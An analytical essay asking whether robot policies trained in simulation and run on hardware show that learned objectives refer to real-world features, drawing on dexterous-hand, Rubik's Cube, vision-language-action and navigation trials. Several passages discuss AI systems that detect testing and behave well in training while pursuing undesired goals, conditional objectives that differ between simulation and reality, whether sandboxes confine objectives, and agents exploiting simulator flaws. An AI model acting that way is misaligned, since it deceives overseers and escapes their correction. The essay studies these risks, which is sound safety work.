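# Sim-to-real transfer as evidence about what learned objectives refer to

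## The question, and the terms it needs

Sim-to-real transfer means training a robot's control program in a computer simulation and then running it on physical hardware. Engineers do this because learning by trial and error takes millions of attempts, and a real machine is too slow and fragile to make that many. Some writers on AI safety also draw a more general conclusion from the practice. If a program learns to pursue something in a simulation and keeps pursuing it outside, they infer that its goal was never specific to the simulation, and that the goals of a far more capable system would also carry over to the real world. Whether this inference holds depends on what a program's "goal" is and what such a goal can be about.

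### A cube in a robot hand

One example, a robot hand turning a cube, is enough to state the problem. In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018), Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues at the AI company OpenAI trained a controller for a five-fingered robot hand. A person sets a cube on the palm, the software picks a target orientation, and the fingers have to turn the cube until it roughly matches. The software then picks a new target. Successes are counted until the cube falls, 80 seconds pass without a success, or the count reaches 50. *DeXtreme* (2022) repeated the task on other hardware, with a tolerance of 0.4 radians (about 23 degrees), and *PTLD* (2026) repeated it with a hand that relies only on touch and joint sensing.

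The controller learned entirely in a simulator, a program that tracks quantities such as the cube's position and the speed of each joint, and updates them in small time steps using approximate rules of physics. This simulator simplified the physics considerably. It applied turning force directly to the joints, whereas the real hand pulls on tendons, and it treated the fingertips and cube as rigid. To keep the controller from relying on any one version of these errors, the team varied friction, masses and many other properties between practice episodes, a method called domain randomization. After about 100 years of simulated practice, the controller was run on the physical hand with no further training, which engineers call zero-shot transfer. Its median number of successes in a row was 50 in simulation, the maximum, and 13 on the real hand. Strictly, the sim-to-real gap is the controller's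 shortfall against the best controller anyone could run on the real hand, so the drop from 50 to 13 is not quite the same thing, and nobody knows how well that best controller would do.

Thirteen is well short of perfect, but the hand clearly turns real cubes towards real targets. This result fits at least three accounts of what the controller's objective was about.

The learned objective might have been about an entry in the simulator's table. This is the state-entry reading. The entry is a simulator-specific variable, meaning that it exists only in the simulator, so nothing on the laboratory bench could satisfy an objective about it. The hand would still turn the real cube, because real inputs resemble simulated ones closely enough to trigger the same finger movements, much as a wooden decoy triggers a duck's approach.

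On the shared-feature reading, the objective was about the orientation of the cube, wherever there is a cube to turn. A shared feature is a property that both simulated and physical situations can have. (Whether a simulated cube has an orientation in the same sense as a wooden one is itself open to dispute.)

On the conditional reading, the objective is about one thing in simulation and another in reality. Here, it would be about the cube's orientation in the simulator and something else on the bench. Pursuing that other goal would also have to involve turning the cube, at least during the trials, or the experimenters would have noticed. This is far-fetched for a robot hand, but less so for a system that can work out whether it is being tested.

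We can't decide between these from the wiring of the hand. The controller received the positions of the fingertips, the position of the cube, and the rotation still separating the cube from its target. The team left out the cube's own orientation by accident and found that this made little difference. In simulation, the software computed the remaining rotation from the table and added noise. On the bench, the rotation came from motion-capture cameras or from a second network that estimated the cube's pose from ordinary video. So the controller had access to the table entry and the cube only through a number, which came from the table in simulation and from the cube on the bench. *PTLD* lacks even this number, so any information about orientation has to come from touch and joint signals. Theories of reference, which are philosophers' accounts of how words and thoughts come to be about things,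 address what makes an internal state about the cube rather than the table or the number.

### Why the reward does not settle it

It is tempting to answer that the objective was whatever the designers rewarded. This runs together two things. The controller is a policy: a trained function that maps what a system observes, and sometimes its memory, to actions. A reward function is the score that designers use in training to decide which policies to strengthen. For the cube, the reward at each time step t was

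r(t) = d(t) − d(t+1)

where d is the angle between the cube and its target. Each step earns whatever angle it removes. Over a whole attempt the intermediate terms cancel and leave the starting angle minus the final one, so a cube that starts a quarter-turn away (1.57 radians) and finishes 0.4 radians away earns 1.17 by any route. Reaching the target adds 5, and dropping the cube costs 20.

The learned objective is what the trained policy's behaviour is directed at, if it is directed at anything. Reward shapes this objective during training but plays no part afterwards. The physical hand would have moved in the same way if the reward formula had been deleted the night before. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) makes this point about trained systems in general, and uses a maze example to show how the learned objective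 can differ from the reward. If every door in the training mazes is red, a reward for reaching a door and a reward for reaching something red agree in every training maze. When the trained agent is later placed among blue doors and red objects that are not doors, it may reliably head for the doors or reliably head for the red objects.

The cube case has the same structure. Inside the simulator, the table entry always matches the cube's orientation, so a policy directed at either one earns the same reward. A policy with a conditional objective also earns the full reward, because the half of its objective that concerns reality never applies there. DeepMind (2022) describes a more worrying case, in which a system pursues an undesired goal but is capable enough to expect penalties for showing it. Such a system would behave in training just like one with the intended goal. *Goal Misgeneralization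 in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) compares the difficulty to inverse reinforcement learning, in which researchers try to infer a reward function from behaviour, but more than one reward function may fit the behaviour.

Training has biases, for instance towards simpler solutions, and these might make one candidate objective much more likely than another. But this doesn't follow from the reward function, so it is a further claim about learning that needs its own evidence.

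Practical reward functions make the identification even harder. *PTLD* rewards small rotational distance and success, but also streaks of successes, fingertip contact, a centred object and natural-looking finger movements. Few people would conclude from the streak bonus that the trained policy pursues streaks.

Failures in new conditions are of two kinds, which differ in how much they reveal about the learned objective. A robot hand that fumbles the cube shows a capability failure, which reveals little about any goal. The other kind is goal misgeneralization, in which a system stays competent but pursues something unintended. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) point out in *Goal Misgeneralization* that this can happen even when the designers specified the task correctly.

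### Two senses of "goal"

The phrase "directed at" is ambiguous because researchers use "goal" in two senses. In the behavioural sense, a system's goal is the objective that best explains what it does. Hubinger and colleagues call this the behavioural objective and define it as the one that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover. They also note that the definition is weak, because even a bottle cap has a behavioural objective under it, which is to behave like a bottle cap.

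The other sense requires an internal representation of the objective. For Hubinger and colleagues, a system optimizes only if it searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it doesn't optimize in this sense because it does no such search. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) uses a looser test, under which a policy plans towards internally represented goals if it consistently selects behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. The representation could be implicit in the network's weights and activations rather than held in a separate module.

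"Turn the cube to the target" describes the robot hand well in the behavioural sense, but it is much less clear whether the hand has a goal in the internal sense. In *AGI safety from first principles*, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo (2020) distinguishes the objectives a system was designed to do well at from its own goals. He guesses that game-playing programs such as OpenAI Five do well at their design objectives without understanding them. OpenAI trained the hand with the same reinforcement-learning system that produced OpenAI Five, so on Ngo's view the hand may well have no goal of its own.

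This makes it hard to use the hand as evidence about goals. If only behaviour matters, the state-entry and shared-feature readings predict the same finger movements, so a successful trial does not favour either one. The readings do differ if internal representation matters, but the hand may be the wrong kind of system to show the difference.

### Ngo's argument from concepts

Ngo's essay contains the clearest early statement of the idea that goals learned in simulation carry over to reality. He notes that no training environment is as large or long-lasting as the real world, so it is not obvious why a trained system would develop large ambitions. He answers that an agent can frame its goals in any concepts it has, including concepts about its own thinking, rules of conduct or outcomes in the outside world. Those goals generalize to new circumstances to the extent that the concepts do. Intelligent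 agents are also good at abstracting away differences between things that are similar at a high level. Ngo concludes that an agent which learned to value certain things in a simulation might also value the real things that correspond to them, even though reality is far larger.

A footnote supports this with a thought experiment in which someone pulls you out of a simulation into a real world quite similar to the one you knew. Ngo expects that by default you would still want good food and fulfilling relationships, despite the upheaval in your picture of what exists. The intuition is strong, but much of its strength comes from the set-up, which stipulates that the new world resembles the old one. A reader's concept of food also already covers any food they might meet, and it is in doubt whether a trained network's concepts extend in this way. Ngo calls attempts to describe such generalisation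 difficult and speculative. The robot hand is appealing partly because it looks like a real case of what the footnote describes hypothetically.

Ngo and colleagues later added a reason to expect goals to generalise widely. Training may favour goals that are simple to represent, and "follow instructions" may be simpler than "follow instructions in English". OpenAI trained the language model InstructGPT to follow instructions in English, and it also followed them in French. By the same reasoning, training should favour "turn the cube" over "turn the cube, but only in a simulator". This inference is uncertain because a goal's simplicity depends on the concepts the network uses to represent it. If the network's concept of a cube already includes being in the simulator, the restriction doesn't make the goal more complex.

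The same paper gives some support to the conditional reading. A policy aware of its situation might detect whether it is in the real world or a simulation, and use that to assess which misbehaviour its designers will penalise. This concerns behaviour in training more than final goals, but it means the difference between simulation and reality could become one of the features a policy responds to.

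### The cup on the table

A system could carry an attitude over to real objects without pursuing it at any cost. A reader of the 2020 essay asked Ngo about the stock example of an AI that seizes the world's resources to settle a mathematical conjecture. Ngo replied that the example skips the important part, which is what it means to "give" an AI a goal. Suppose a system earns reward for each maths problem it solves, and never has a chance in training to acquire resources. It could have learned to solve problems by any means possible or to solve them by thinking, since the reward fits both.

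Ngo also considered the goal of putting a cup on a table. If this somehow required him to bring about world peace first, he would give up on the cup rather than adopt world peace as a subgoal. His explanation was that concepts come with a context and people notice when it has changed drastically, not that he has safe values. Similarly, someone who wants a coffee doesn't normally order ten to raise the chance that at least one arrives. On this account, a large-scale goal carries a mental "ignore context" tag. Ngo was quite uncertain whether AI training would produce large-scale or bounded goals by default, though bounded goals seemed more natural to him for jobs such as managing one particular factory.

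Another commenter replied that this is a difference in agency, not in goals. Two systems might both aim to prove a theorem, one by thinking and the other by first converting the galaxy into a computer. The second has the same goal but considers larger and more varied plans. If that is right, a goal's usual context gives less protection than the cup example suggests, because the protection would weaken as planning improved.

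A task-scoped objective is only about outcomes within a bounded task or model, while a world-directed objective is about states of the physical world. An objective can be both. In the robot hand example, an objective about the cube on the hand's palm for the next 80 seconds is about the physical world but limited to the task. So a policy could carry its objective over from simulated cubes to real ones without having any goal beyond the task.

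Where objectives stop matters because some hopes for safe AI assume that they stop early. The engineer Eric Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, pictures advanced AI as a large collection of services rather than a single agent with its own goals. Rohin Shah (2019), in a summary with the same title, defines a service as a system that "delivers bounded results for some task using bounded resources in bounded time". A superhuman translator would count even if it had to know a great deal of history and engineering, because Drexler argues that a narrow task focus does not require narrow knowledge. Reinforcement-learning agents also count if they work in separate episodes, as the cube policy does. According to this argument, a service optimized for a bounded task will not plan for the long term, so it will have no use for money, influence or its own survival except where these help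 before the task ends.

Shah doubted that this answered the usual worry, which is about systems that keep learning or planning while in use. Ngo's objection is more directly about simulation. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), he noted that many researchers expect the first highly capable systems to come from training agents in simulated worlds, and argued that such agents "wouldn't be bounded in the way predicted" even if people then used them as services. A similar doubt applies to any sandbox, meaning a simulated or isolated environment in which people train, test or run an AI. A sandbox may stop a system's actions from reaching the world, but it may not limit what the system's objective is about.

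### The inference, step by step

The argument from the robot hand to the sandbox needs at least these premises:

1. Some policies trained only in simulation perform the same task on physical hardware, with no further training.
2. The behaviour of such a policy is directed at something. It has a learned objective, and not merely a stock of reactions that happen to work in both places.
3. The objective is the same in both places. A conditional objective would break this step.
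4. An objective that guides behaviour in both places attaches to a shared feature, since the simulator-specific variable does not exist on the hardware. This step fails if real inputs can set off the behaviour in the way a decoy does.
5. An objective that attaches to a shared feature covers instances of that feature beyond the task at hand, including instances outside the sandbox while the system is still inside it.
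6. What holds for narrow robot policies also holds for much more capable systems, including systems that can tell simulation from reality.

The conclusion is that a capable system trained in a sandbox would tend to have a world-directed objective, and that the sandbox would not confine this objective.

A hardware trial directly tests only premise 1. Premise 5 is probably the most demanding, and it is the one that Ngo's cup example calls into question. The robot hand never had to seek out a cube, because an experimenter put one on its palm. It could turn a real cube under those conditions even if, in the simulator, it had no tendency to act for the sake of cubes outside the simulator.

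## Trials on physical robots of policies trained in simulation

Engineers can test the first of those premises by running a policy trained only in simulation on a physical robot. Trials since the 1990s have confirmed that such policies can work, though success rates range from zero to about eight in ten, depending on the task and how the team built the simulator. The trials are also relevant to the later premises, because domain randomization, the main technique for getting a policy to transfer, works by limiting what the policy can depend on.

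### How domain randomization works

A simulator's builders know the true friction of a surface or mass of a cube only roughly, so domain randomization varies such settings during training. It has four steps:

1. The team lists the settings that the simulator may have wrong and chooses a range for each, often centred on a value measured on the real robot.
2. At the start of every practice episode, the software draws a value for each setting and keeps it until the episode ends. Some kinds of noise change at every time step instead.
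3. The learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise its average score over all these episodes.
4. The team copies the finished policy to the robot and trains it no further.

Write ξ for the full list of settings, p for the distribution from which the software draws them, and R(τ) for the total reward in an episode τ. Training looks for the policy π that maximizes

J(π) = E_ξ [ E_τ [ R(τ) ] ]

where ξ comes from p, and τ comes from running π under the settings ξ. The inner average covers chance events within one version of the simulator, and the outer average covers all the versions.

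Suppose policy A has adapted its grip to one friction value and earns a reward of 10 there but only 2 at any other value. Policy B earns 7 at every value. In a simulator fixed at the value A adapted to, training favours A. If the episodes are spread evenly over five friction values, including that one, A averages 3.6 and B still earns 7, so training favours B.

Nothing in the formula refers to the real world. In *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain that the aim is to make the simulated variety wide enough to include real observations, not to match reality exactly.

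The ranges that Andrychowicz and colleagues chose for their cube-turning hand give an idea of the scale.

| Setting | Variation between episodes |
|---|---|
| Size of the cube | multiplied by 0.95 to 1.05 |
| Masses of the cube and the parts of the hand | multiplied by 0.5 to 1.5 |
| Surface friction | multiplied by 0.7 to 1.3 |
| Damping of the hand's joints | multiplied by 0.3 to 3.0 |
| Strength of the motors' response | multiplied by 0.75 to 1.5 |
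| Gravity, in each direction | plus a random amount drawn from N(0, 0.4) m/s² |

The team also added effects the simulator lacked. Motors responded late or with some slack, tracking markers froze briefly as they sometimes do in the laboratory, and small random forces pushed the cube. For the network that read camera images, the software varied the lighting, materials and camera positions.

### Minimal simulations

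Training robot controllers in simulation is older than deep learning. In the 1990s, researchers in evolutionary robotics evolved controllers by scoring a population of candidates and building the next generation from the best. This was very slow on real robots. Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis*, cites a run that took 65 hours to evolve a controller that could move a small robot around without hitting things. Simulation was faster, but critics expected that as robots grew more complicated, a simulator accurate enough to guarantee transfer would take too long to build and run.

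Jakobi proposed that a simulator has to be accurate only about the things a controller uses. The designer picks a "base set" of interactions between robot and environment, such as the way an infrared sensor responds to a nearby object, and models those with some care. The program also needs other values and processes to run, which Jakobi called the "implementation aspects" of the simulation, and the designer fills these in arbitrarily. He argued that a controller will transfer if its behaviour depends only on the base set and can tolerate errors in how the simulator models that set. To push evolution towards such controllers, he varied the implementation aspects at random in his "minimal simulations", so that a controller relying on them could not score well consistently. He hypothesized that a simulation built this way could be as inaccurate or incomplete as the designer liked.

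Jakobi tested transfer to reality on two robots, using simulations built from little more than look-up tables. A small wheeled robot performed a simple memory task. A gantry robot at the University of Sussex learned to tell a triangle from a square by sight and steer towards the triangle, and it also did so in the real world under very noisy conditions. He counted a transfer as successful if the robot reliably did the task in reality, whether or not it moved as it had in simulation.

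Jakobi's distinction between base set and implementation aspects is close to the one between shared features and simulator-specific variables. A controller that met his conditions would depend only on shared features. But this concerns what the controller's behaviour depends on, whereas the shared-feature reading concerns what its objective is about. Nor does it settle which shared feature matters. A controller that steers towards triangles might respond to the whole shape or only to a slanted edge, since both are present in the simulator and the laboratory.

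In the late 1990s, researchers extended the approach to a legged robot. A controller evolved in a minimal simulation coordinated its sixteen motors, and the robot wandered, steered around obstacles and backed away from anything it bumped into. Deep learning researchers adopted randomization around 2017. Tobin and colleagues (2017) varied textures, lighting and camera settings so that a network trained on rendered images could guide a real robot's grasps, and Peng and colleagues (2017) varied the simulator's physics.

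### The cube with parts of the randomization removed

The cube-turning hand is unusually informative because the team retrained it several times with some or all of the randomization removed, then ran ten trials of each policy on the physical hand. With everything randomized, the hand achieved 50, 41, 29, 27, 14, 12, 6, 4, 4 and 1 consecutive successes, a median of 13. The median was 8.5 without observation noise, 2 with fixed physics settings, and 2 without added effects such as delays and slack. A policy trained with no randomization had a median of 0 and a maximum of 6.

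Randomization also increased the simulated practice needed to learn to turn the cube, from about 3 years in one fixed simulator to about 100 years with everything randomized. Some of the extra practice seems to have gone into learning to adapt. On the physical hand, policies with memory had a median of 13 successful rotations in a row, while two versions without memory had medians of 3.5 and 3. In the fixed simulator, however, a memoryless policy learned just as quickly as one with memory. A policy with memory can presumably work out from the first few seconds of contact how heavy or slippery the cube is, and readings of the network's internal state support this.

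Changes to the task also affected the results. Locking one wrist joint raised the median to 28.5. The median was 11.5 when cameras, instead of motion capture, located the cube. It fell to 5 with an eight-sided prism, even after further training on that shape, and the hand never managed more than a few rotations in a row with a ball.

These success counts mainly measure motor skill. The policies trained with and without randomization had the same reward, the same kind of target and the same inputs, so the simpler explanation for the unrandomized policy's failure is that it couldn't control a real cube, not that its objective concerned only simulated ones. We therefore can't infer the policy's objective from its failure.

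Randomization does little to separate the state-entry reading from the shared-feature reading. It penalizes dependence on anything that varies independently of the reward, such as friction. The table entry for the cube's orientation does not vary independently of the reward, because the simulator computes the reward from that entry in every episode, however wide the randomization ranges are.

The conditional reading is less plausible. If randomization works as intended, the real hand is one more variant among thousands, and the policy has little information with which to identify it as real. A policy cannot act on a difference it cannot detect, so a conditional objective is very unlikely for the hand. The argument would not extend to a system with enough information to recognise a simulator.

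### Automatic domain randomization and the Rubik's Cube

Choosing the ranges by hand is difficult. If they are too narrow, the policy fails on hardware, and if they are too wide from the start, it may never learn. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, automated the choice. Their algorithm, automatic domain randomization, starts with a single simulated environment that the team matched to measurements of the real hand, so every range begins with zero width. The algorithm then repeats the following cycle:

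1. Pick one setting at random and fix it at the lower or upper edge of its current range.
2. Draw all the other settings at random and record how well the policy does.
3. Once there are enough results for that edge, average them.
4. If the average is above a high threshold, move the edge outwards by a fixed step. If it is below a low threshold, move the edge inwards.

The simulation thus becomes more varied only when the policy can handle the current range of conditions. By the end of training, simulated gravity ranged from 6 to 14 m/s², compared with about 9.8 on Earth, and the plain cube weighed from 23 to 179 grams.

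The team measured the breadth of the variety as

H = (1/d) Σ log(width of range i)

summed over the d settings, so a rise of 0.1 means that the ranges are on average about 10% wider. They first tested the method on the plain cube. A policy trained with the hand-chosen ranges of 2018 had a median of 1 on the updated hardware. A policy trained for the same time with automatic ranges, which were at least 1.6 times as wide on this measure, had a median of 11.5. A third policy reached 42, with ranges about 30% wider again. Because it also trained for much longer and on more computers, its gain can't be put down to variety alone.

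The Rubik's Cube was a harder test. The hand had to make two kinds of move: turning the top face by 90 degrees and flipping the whole cube to bring another face to the top. The team ran ten trials per policy, all with the same fixed sequence of 43 moves. To save labour, each trial began with a solved cube and the hand scrambled it, which takes as many moves as solving it.

| Training | How the face angles reached the policy | Average moves completed | Trials reaching half the sequence | Trials completing it |
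|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-chosen ranges | Sensors inside the cube | 1.8 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Automatic ranges, two weeks | Sensors inside the cube | 3.8 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Automatic ranges, months | Sensors inside the cube | 17.8 | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Automatic ranges, months, best policy | Sensors inside the cube | 26.8 | 6 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| The same best policy | Cameras only | 12.8 | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

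The best policy was trained on roughly 13,000 years of simulated practice. It completed the task in two of ten trials on the physical robot. With so few trials, the 95% confidence interval for its underlying completion rate runs from about 3% to 56%.

The team did not count the observations that are more relevant here. The hand sometimes turned the wrong face by accident, and the best policies usually turned it back and then made the original move without a new instruction. When a grip failed, the hand often tried another. It also kept completing some moves when the experimenters put a rubber glove on it, strapped fingers together, covered it with a blanket or poked the cube with a plush giraffe, none of which had occurred in training.

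The policy's recovery from wrong turns is reasonable evidence for premise 2, that the behaviour is directed at something, because a stock of fixed reactions would be less likely to undo a mistake and resume. But it is evidence about goals only in the behavioural sense. The policy receives both the current and target face angles, so a wrong turn immediately increases the difference between them. A system that has learned to reduce that difference will correct mistakes without representing anything about cubes. Jakobi had already noted that controllers which constantly correct themselves cope best with an inaccurate simulator.

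### How much of the goal the engineers supply

The policy that controlled the Rubik's Cube hand learned to carry out individual moves, and had no goal of solving the cube that could carry over to reality. Ordinary puzzle software worked out the sequence of moves, and the policy received one move at a time as a target. In training, the targets were randomly chosen flips and turns, so the team could test the hand by having it scramble a solved cube. If the policy had an objective, it was to match whatever target it was given.

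In the plain cube task, too, the target is an input that the experimenter's software can change at any moment. The same is true of *DeXtreme*, where the targets could be any orientation, while the earlier hand was given only targets that left a flat face pointing up.

The engineers also built the link between the policy's inputs and the real object. Andrychowicz and colleagues trained a network to estimate the plain cube's pose from video, using a million simulated scenes labelled with the true poses from the simulator. Its average error was about 5 degrees and 9 millimetres on real photographs, compared with 2.7 degrees and 3 millimetres on rendered images.

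In the Rubik's Cube project, an estimator trained without randomization had an average orientation error of 4 degrees in simulation and 129 degrees on real images. A policy that tracks the cube when connected to a good estimator would, if connected to this one, receive estimates almost unrelated to the cube in its hand. So what the policy's behaviour tracks in the real world depends heavily on a separate component that people designed, trained and checked for that purpose.

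The teams also made the physical set-up fit the interface. The 2018 team did not give the policy readings from the hand's touch sensors, because the sensors would have been hard to simulate. The team also used a white background for the camera trials and wiped the cube between trials. The 2019 team cut a corner out of each centre sticker on the Rubik's Cube for the camera-only tests, because the face angles of an ordinary cube are ambiguous in a single picture.

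The estimator and the policy arguably form a single system whose behaviour tracks real cubes. People supplied the estimator, but animals don't design their own eyes either, and nobody concludes that their goals are not about the things they see. This is a fair reason to think the combined system can have an objective about the cube. But the argument about sandboxes also assumes that learning by itself will connect an objective to things outside the simulator, and in these trials people deliberately built much of that connection. The developers of a sandboxed AI would have no reason to build it an estimator that connected its goals to the outside world.

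### Policies that act from camera images

Policies that map camera images directly to movements provide a stronger test, because no separate estimator gives them the object's position. Two projects from 2026 show how well such policies work.

The first is the work by Jin and colleagues, who used a vision-language-action model. This is a network that takes a camera image and a written instruction and outputs movements of a robot's arms. They trained it on 100 simulated demonstrations for each of five tasks, which included ringing a bell, placing a cup and stacking two bowls. At this stage there was no reward, and the network simply learned to reproduce the demonstrated movements. The team then varied one thing at a time in training and ran more than 10,000 real trials over the whole project, under different tablecloths, lights, objects and positions. Averaging their results over the five tasks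 gives these success rates on the real robot:

| Varied in training | Average real-world success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7% |
| Irrelevant objects on the table | 8% |
| Lighting | 13% |
| Background | 15% |
| Camera position | 21% |
| Table height | 27% |
| All five | 38% |

Success rates differed widely between tasks. With all five factors varied, the robot stacked the bowls in 63% of trials but hit a block with a hammer in only 12%. Changing the background at every frame instead of once per episode raised success by 2 to 13 percentage points, depending on the task. More realistic rendering also helped, but only up to a certain level of realism.

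Geometry mattered more than appearance, probably because when the table never moves, the network can learn roughly how far the arm has to go without reading the height from the image. That estimate fails when the height varies. On this interpretation, the added variety made the behaviour depend on the visible position of the object instead of a constant of the simulator. This is the kind of change that Jakobi wanted to force, and it supports the idea that designers can increase a policy's dependence on shared features, though the 7% shows that this doesn't happen automatically.

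Reinforcement learning had a large effect too. The team trained another version of the model by imitation in an unvaried simulator, and it succeeded in 5.6% of real trials. Further training in the same simulator, with a reward for completing the task, raised this to 33.4%. Adding randomization during the reward training raised it to 42.8%. The success rates are consistent with two explanations of the gain from reward training. Rewarding outcomes may have produced a policy directed at outcomes, which then carried over to the real robot. But a policy that practises also gets into many situations that the demonstrations never covered and learns to recover from them, which could also explain the gain.

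The model was built from a language model and a visual encoder that had already learned from large amounts of real-world text and images. When it recognises a real cup, it may be relying on that earlier learning and not on anything from the simulator. Ngo's argument depends on the claim that concepts formed inside a simulator apply to things outside it. The model is weak evidence for that claim because its concepts probably came from real-world data, even though it was trained on the task in simulation.

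The second project, *ADEPT* (Lee, Yin and colleagues, 2026), trained robot arms with many-jointed hands to pick up a peg lying on a table, reorient it in the hand and push it into a matching hole. One of the robots also had to stand a plate in a dish rack. A teacher policy first learned by reinforcement learning with privileged information from the simulator, including the object's shape and position and the pose the object had to reach. A student policy then learned to reproduce the teacher's actions from two camera images and the robot's own joint readings. Only the student ran on the real robot, and it received neither the object's pose nor a target pose.

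Each student had ten trials per task. On an arm with a four-fingered hand, the student inserted a star-shaped peg 5 times and a more awkward peg, with one square leg and one round leg, 3 times. It placed the plate 6 times. In simulation, the camera-only students for this hand had succeeded 65% of the time with the star-shaped peg and 47% with the awkward one, so the drop on hardware was moderate. On a second robot with five fingers, a student using only cameras inserted the awkward peg 3 times, and one that also had fingertip touch sensors did so 8 times. If touch made no difference, a gap at least that large would still occur in about 7% of such comparisons.

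All the students reached the object in every trial. Of the 25 failures, 19 came while the robot was grasping, lifting or turning the object, and 6 while it was lining the object up or putting it in place. Failures often coincided with a wrong estimate of the peg's orientation when the fingers hid it. Without touch, the student often reopened its hand after a grasp, dropped the peg and tried again. If a plate lay upside down, the policy had to flip it over and grasp it again, which it could not do before training on that task.

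The objection from hand-built interfaces applies only partly to these trials. Each student policy learned one task, so the target was encoded in its trained weights rather than supplied by an engineer. The network had to pick out the peg and the hole from the images and keep responding to the real peg through several seconds of contact. A wooden decoy can trigger a single reaction in a duck, but it is harder to see how a chance resemblance could let a robot complete a whole insertion.

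The engineers instead contributed during training, when the student also had to predict the corners of a box around the peg and the simulator supplied the correct answers. An earlier stage of practice taught the student to perceive and lift the peg before it learned insertion, and a student that skipped this stage failed all ten real trials with each peg. The student learned by copying a teacher, so its training rewarded matching the teacher's movements. A student that matched them perfectly would have scored just as well whatever its objective was, or with no objective.

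### Tuning and publication

"Zero-shot" means that the policy is trained without real data, but engineers still watch the robot fail, revise the simulator and try again. Akkaya and colleagues write that the 2018 result took months of manual tuning, with constant checks on the real hand. Information about the real world therefore reached the policy through people's choices of ranges, sensors and calibration.

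They also learned how much that tuning mattered when they reran the original 2018 policy on their updated equipment in 2019. Its average number of successes fell from 18.8 to 4.0 and its median from 13 to 2, although its median in their updated simulator was still 50. They attribute the drop to changes in the hardware and the simulator since the first trials. A new policy trained with the old ranges did no better. The 2018 transfer was real, but it was to one particular hand in one particular condition. Even that hand's behavior wasn't stable during the 2018 trials, because parts broke often and repairs changed how it behaved.

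Publication also favors successful projects, because a team whose policy never works on hardware has little to report. The literature therefore consists mostly of projects that continued until something worked. Failures appear mainly as comparisons in successful papers, such as the ball that the robot hand could not keep turning or the student policy that skipped a training stage. The number of projects that ended with nothing to publish is unknown.

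This doesn't threaten premise 1, that some policies transfer, but it matters for the conclusion that a capable system trained in a sandbox would tend to have a world-directed objective. "Tend to" is a claim about frequency, which a sample of tuned successes can't support. The comparisons without randomization are closer to what happens when nobody tries to make policies transfer, and they gave a median of zero rotations for the cube and 7% for the vision-language-action model. These low figures give little reassurance about confinement, because they come from robots that dropped or missed things, and a more competent system might not have that problem.

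## Experiments that separate features which coincided in training

Most failures in the hardware trials were clumsy, so we can infer little from them about the policies' objectives. A failure is more informative when the policy stays competent after something it relied on in training is removed or moved. Researchers have found such cases in simulators with exploitable quirks, and have deliberately created others by training an agent where two features always occur together and then testing it where they occur separately.

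### Navigation agents that slid along walls

Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, asked whether a navigation policy that beats another in simulation also beats it on a robot. In their task, an agent starts in an unfamiliar building and receives the distance and direction to its goal at every step. It can move forward 25 centimetres, turn 30 degrees or stop, and it succeeds if it stops within 20 centimetres of the goal.

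The team trained nine agents by reinforcement learning in a simulator called Habitat. They then set up three arrangements of cardboard obstacles in a laboratory room and made a 3D scan of each. Every agent drove the same routes both on a small wheeled robot in the room and in the simulated copy, for a total of 810 runs.

The researchers measured the success rate and success weighted by path length. The second measure gives a run 1 for reaching the goal by the shortest route, less for a longer route and 0 for a failure. For each measure, they computed the correlation between the nine agents' scores in simulation and on the robot. With simulator settings close to those of a public competition, the correlation was 0.60 for the path-weighted score and 0.18 for the success rate. All but one of the agents succeeded nearly every time in simulation, while their success rates on the robot varied widely.

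One cause was that an agent in Habitat that drove into a wall slid along it instead of stopping. Habitat also measured each step as a straight line between its start and end points, even if the line cut through the wall. An agent could therefore push into a corner, slide round it and get credit for a path shorter than any real one. The physical robot had bump sensors that stopped it on contact.

Turning sliding off in the simulator and leaving out simulated motor noise raised the correlation to 0.88 for the path-weighted score and 0.84 for the success rate. The agents did not change, so only the simulator's value as a predictor improved. These settings were the best of 22 combinations the team tried on the same nine agents, so the correlations are probably slightly inflated. *Bi-directional Domain Adaptation for Sim2Real Transfer of Embodied Navigation Agents* (2020) later adopted the change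 to stop agents from exploiting sliding.

According to Kadian and colleagues, policies that exploit sliding "fail disastrously" in the real world. Their own results are milder. Three of the nine agents trained with sliding on and six with it off, and averaging the path-weighted scores within each group gives the following:

| Where the agents ran | Trained with sliding | Trained without sliding |
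|---|---|---|
| Real room | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Simulated copy of the room, sliding on | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Simulated copy of the room, sliding off | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Simulated houses and offices, sliding on | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Simulated houses and offices, sliding off | 0.34 | 0.46 |

In the real room, the agents that had learned with sliding did at least as well as the others. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sliding, because those agents had also trained without motor noise. Their dependence on sliding is clearer in the larger, furnished buildings, where they lost almost half their score when they could no longer slide.

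### Means or end

For these agents, sliding was probably just one way of getting around corners, which they lost outside the simulator. A failed run scores 0 and no run scores more than 1, so an average of 0.61 implies that the three agents reached the goal in at least 61% of their real runs. Agents that pursued sliding for its own sake would have had no reason to stop at the goal.

This is weaker evidence for a shared-feature objective than it may seem, because the agents received the goal's distance and direction as inputs throughout. In the real room, those inputs came from a laser scanner that the team had mounted on the robot. As with the cube, engineers supplied much of the link to the destination. The agents' objective could also be something that exists only in the simulator, such as keeping Habitat's distance count low. Testing for that would require a situation where keeping the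 count low and reaching the goal call for different actions, and the study had none.

Kadian and colleagues mention two other exploits. In one, researchers tried to evolve simulated creatures that could move around, but got tall ones that fell over and somersaulted. Tall objects also fall over in reality, so this exploited the scoring rule more than the simulator. In the other, OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents used flaws in the physics engine to "surf" on top of obstacles. No physical agent could do that, but the flaw only gave the agents another way to move, and it doesn't suggest that they had stopped playing hide-and-seek.

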